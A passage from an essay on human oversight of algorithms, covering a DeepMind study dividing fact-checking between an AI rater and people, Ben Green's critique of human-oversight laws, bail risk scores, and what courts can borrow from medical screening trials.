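In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied a similar division of work at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini answers. An AI rater checked each sentence for accuracy 50 times, searching the web each time, and the share of runs that agreed served as its confidence. The rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people.

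On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people did better, with 71.3% right compared with 60.5%. Giving them those sentences raised overall accuracy by:

(280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

That brought the total to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on a new set.

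They then tested nine kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and quotations from sources, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. This also suggests why GPT-4o's probabilities helped so little on uncertain statements, since people learn almost nothing from a probability near 50% but can use a quotation to decide whether a statement is true.

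With this help, the divided system reached 91.3%, up from 89.3%. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the people with help took part later and many could have done the task before. In a final round, the divided system reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no help. In that round, the quotations made no significant difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. An agency that tests its display only once, on beginners, could therefore keep using it after it has begun to make experienced staff less accurate.

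### Can a human overseer make a bad tool acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) examines 41 such policies. The evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm, and to blame the person operating it when something goes wrong.

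The bail studies support parts of this. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made the score's decisions worse, and Albright's results suggest that a recommendation can shift blame. Blame can also shift the other way. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges in pretrial hearings who cited risk scores selectively to justify harsh treatment. The scores made the judges' decisions look legitimate, whereas Green mainly worries about the reverse.

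De-Arteaga and colleagues offer the best evidence against the first step, because the Allegheny screeners limited the damage from a faulty tool. Sterz and colleagues argue that the useful question is when oversight works, and look for the answer in the design of the system, the overseer and the working environment. The screeners had good conditions on all three counts, but many overseers don't. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025).

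These replies do not refute the second step. If oversight works only under good conditions, a law that requires only an overseer still lets an agency adopt a bad tool without providing those conditions. Gaube and colleagues also worry about an illusion of control, and add that regulators will find it hard to test whether oversight meets a legal standard.

Green proposes putting the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case. This is a better starting point than simply requiring a person's involvement, as some of the legal duties described earlier do. But advance review couldn't have caught the Allegheny fault, which appeared only once the tool was running. An agency would still need people with independent information,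 and someone to measure whether those people catch errors.

### What carries over from medicine

Clinical testing methods carry over best. A court or agency can measure how people alone, the algorithm alone and the two together perform on the same cases, as hospitals do, and record a person's judgment before showing them the algorithm's. It can also run a new tool at first without showing staff its scores, which might have revealed the Allegheny fault before any screener saw a wrong score. People in these settings also need independent information, as the Allegheny screeners showed.

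Letting software decide the cases where it is most confident worked for both chest X-rays and fact-checking, but that doesn't justify doing the same in court. If a screening programme recalls a healthy woman, further tests usually reveal the false alarm within weeks, whereas the mistake stays hidden when a court detains someone who would have caused no trouble. Screening finds extra cancers by acting whenever either the person or the algorithm flags a case. In court, the same rule would jail more people and leave fewer outcomes to learn from.

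The cut-offs need local evidence too, because they depend on how bad each kind of mistake is, and no medical trial can show how to weigh a night in jail against a missed court date. Savings in staff time also need local evidence, because MASAI saved work by removing a second reader, while a judge or call screener usually decides alone.

Courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, an advantage many hospitals lack. A court could go further and randomly choose the cases in which judges see a recommendation. It still wouldn't know how the people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released, so it should compare judges only at the same release rate and publish its assumptions about the missing outcomes.
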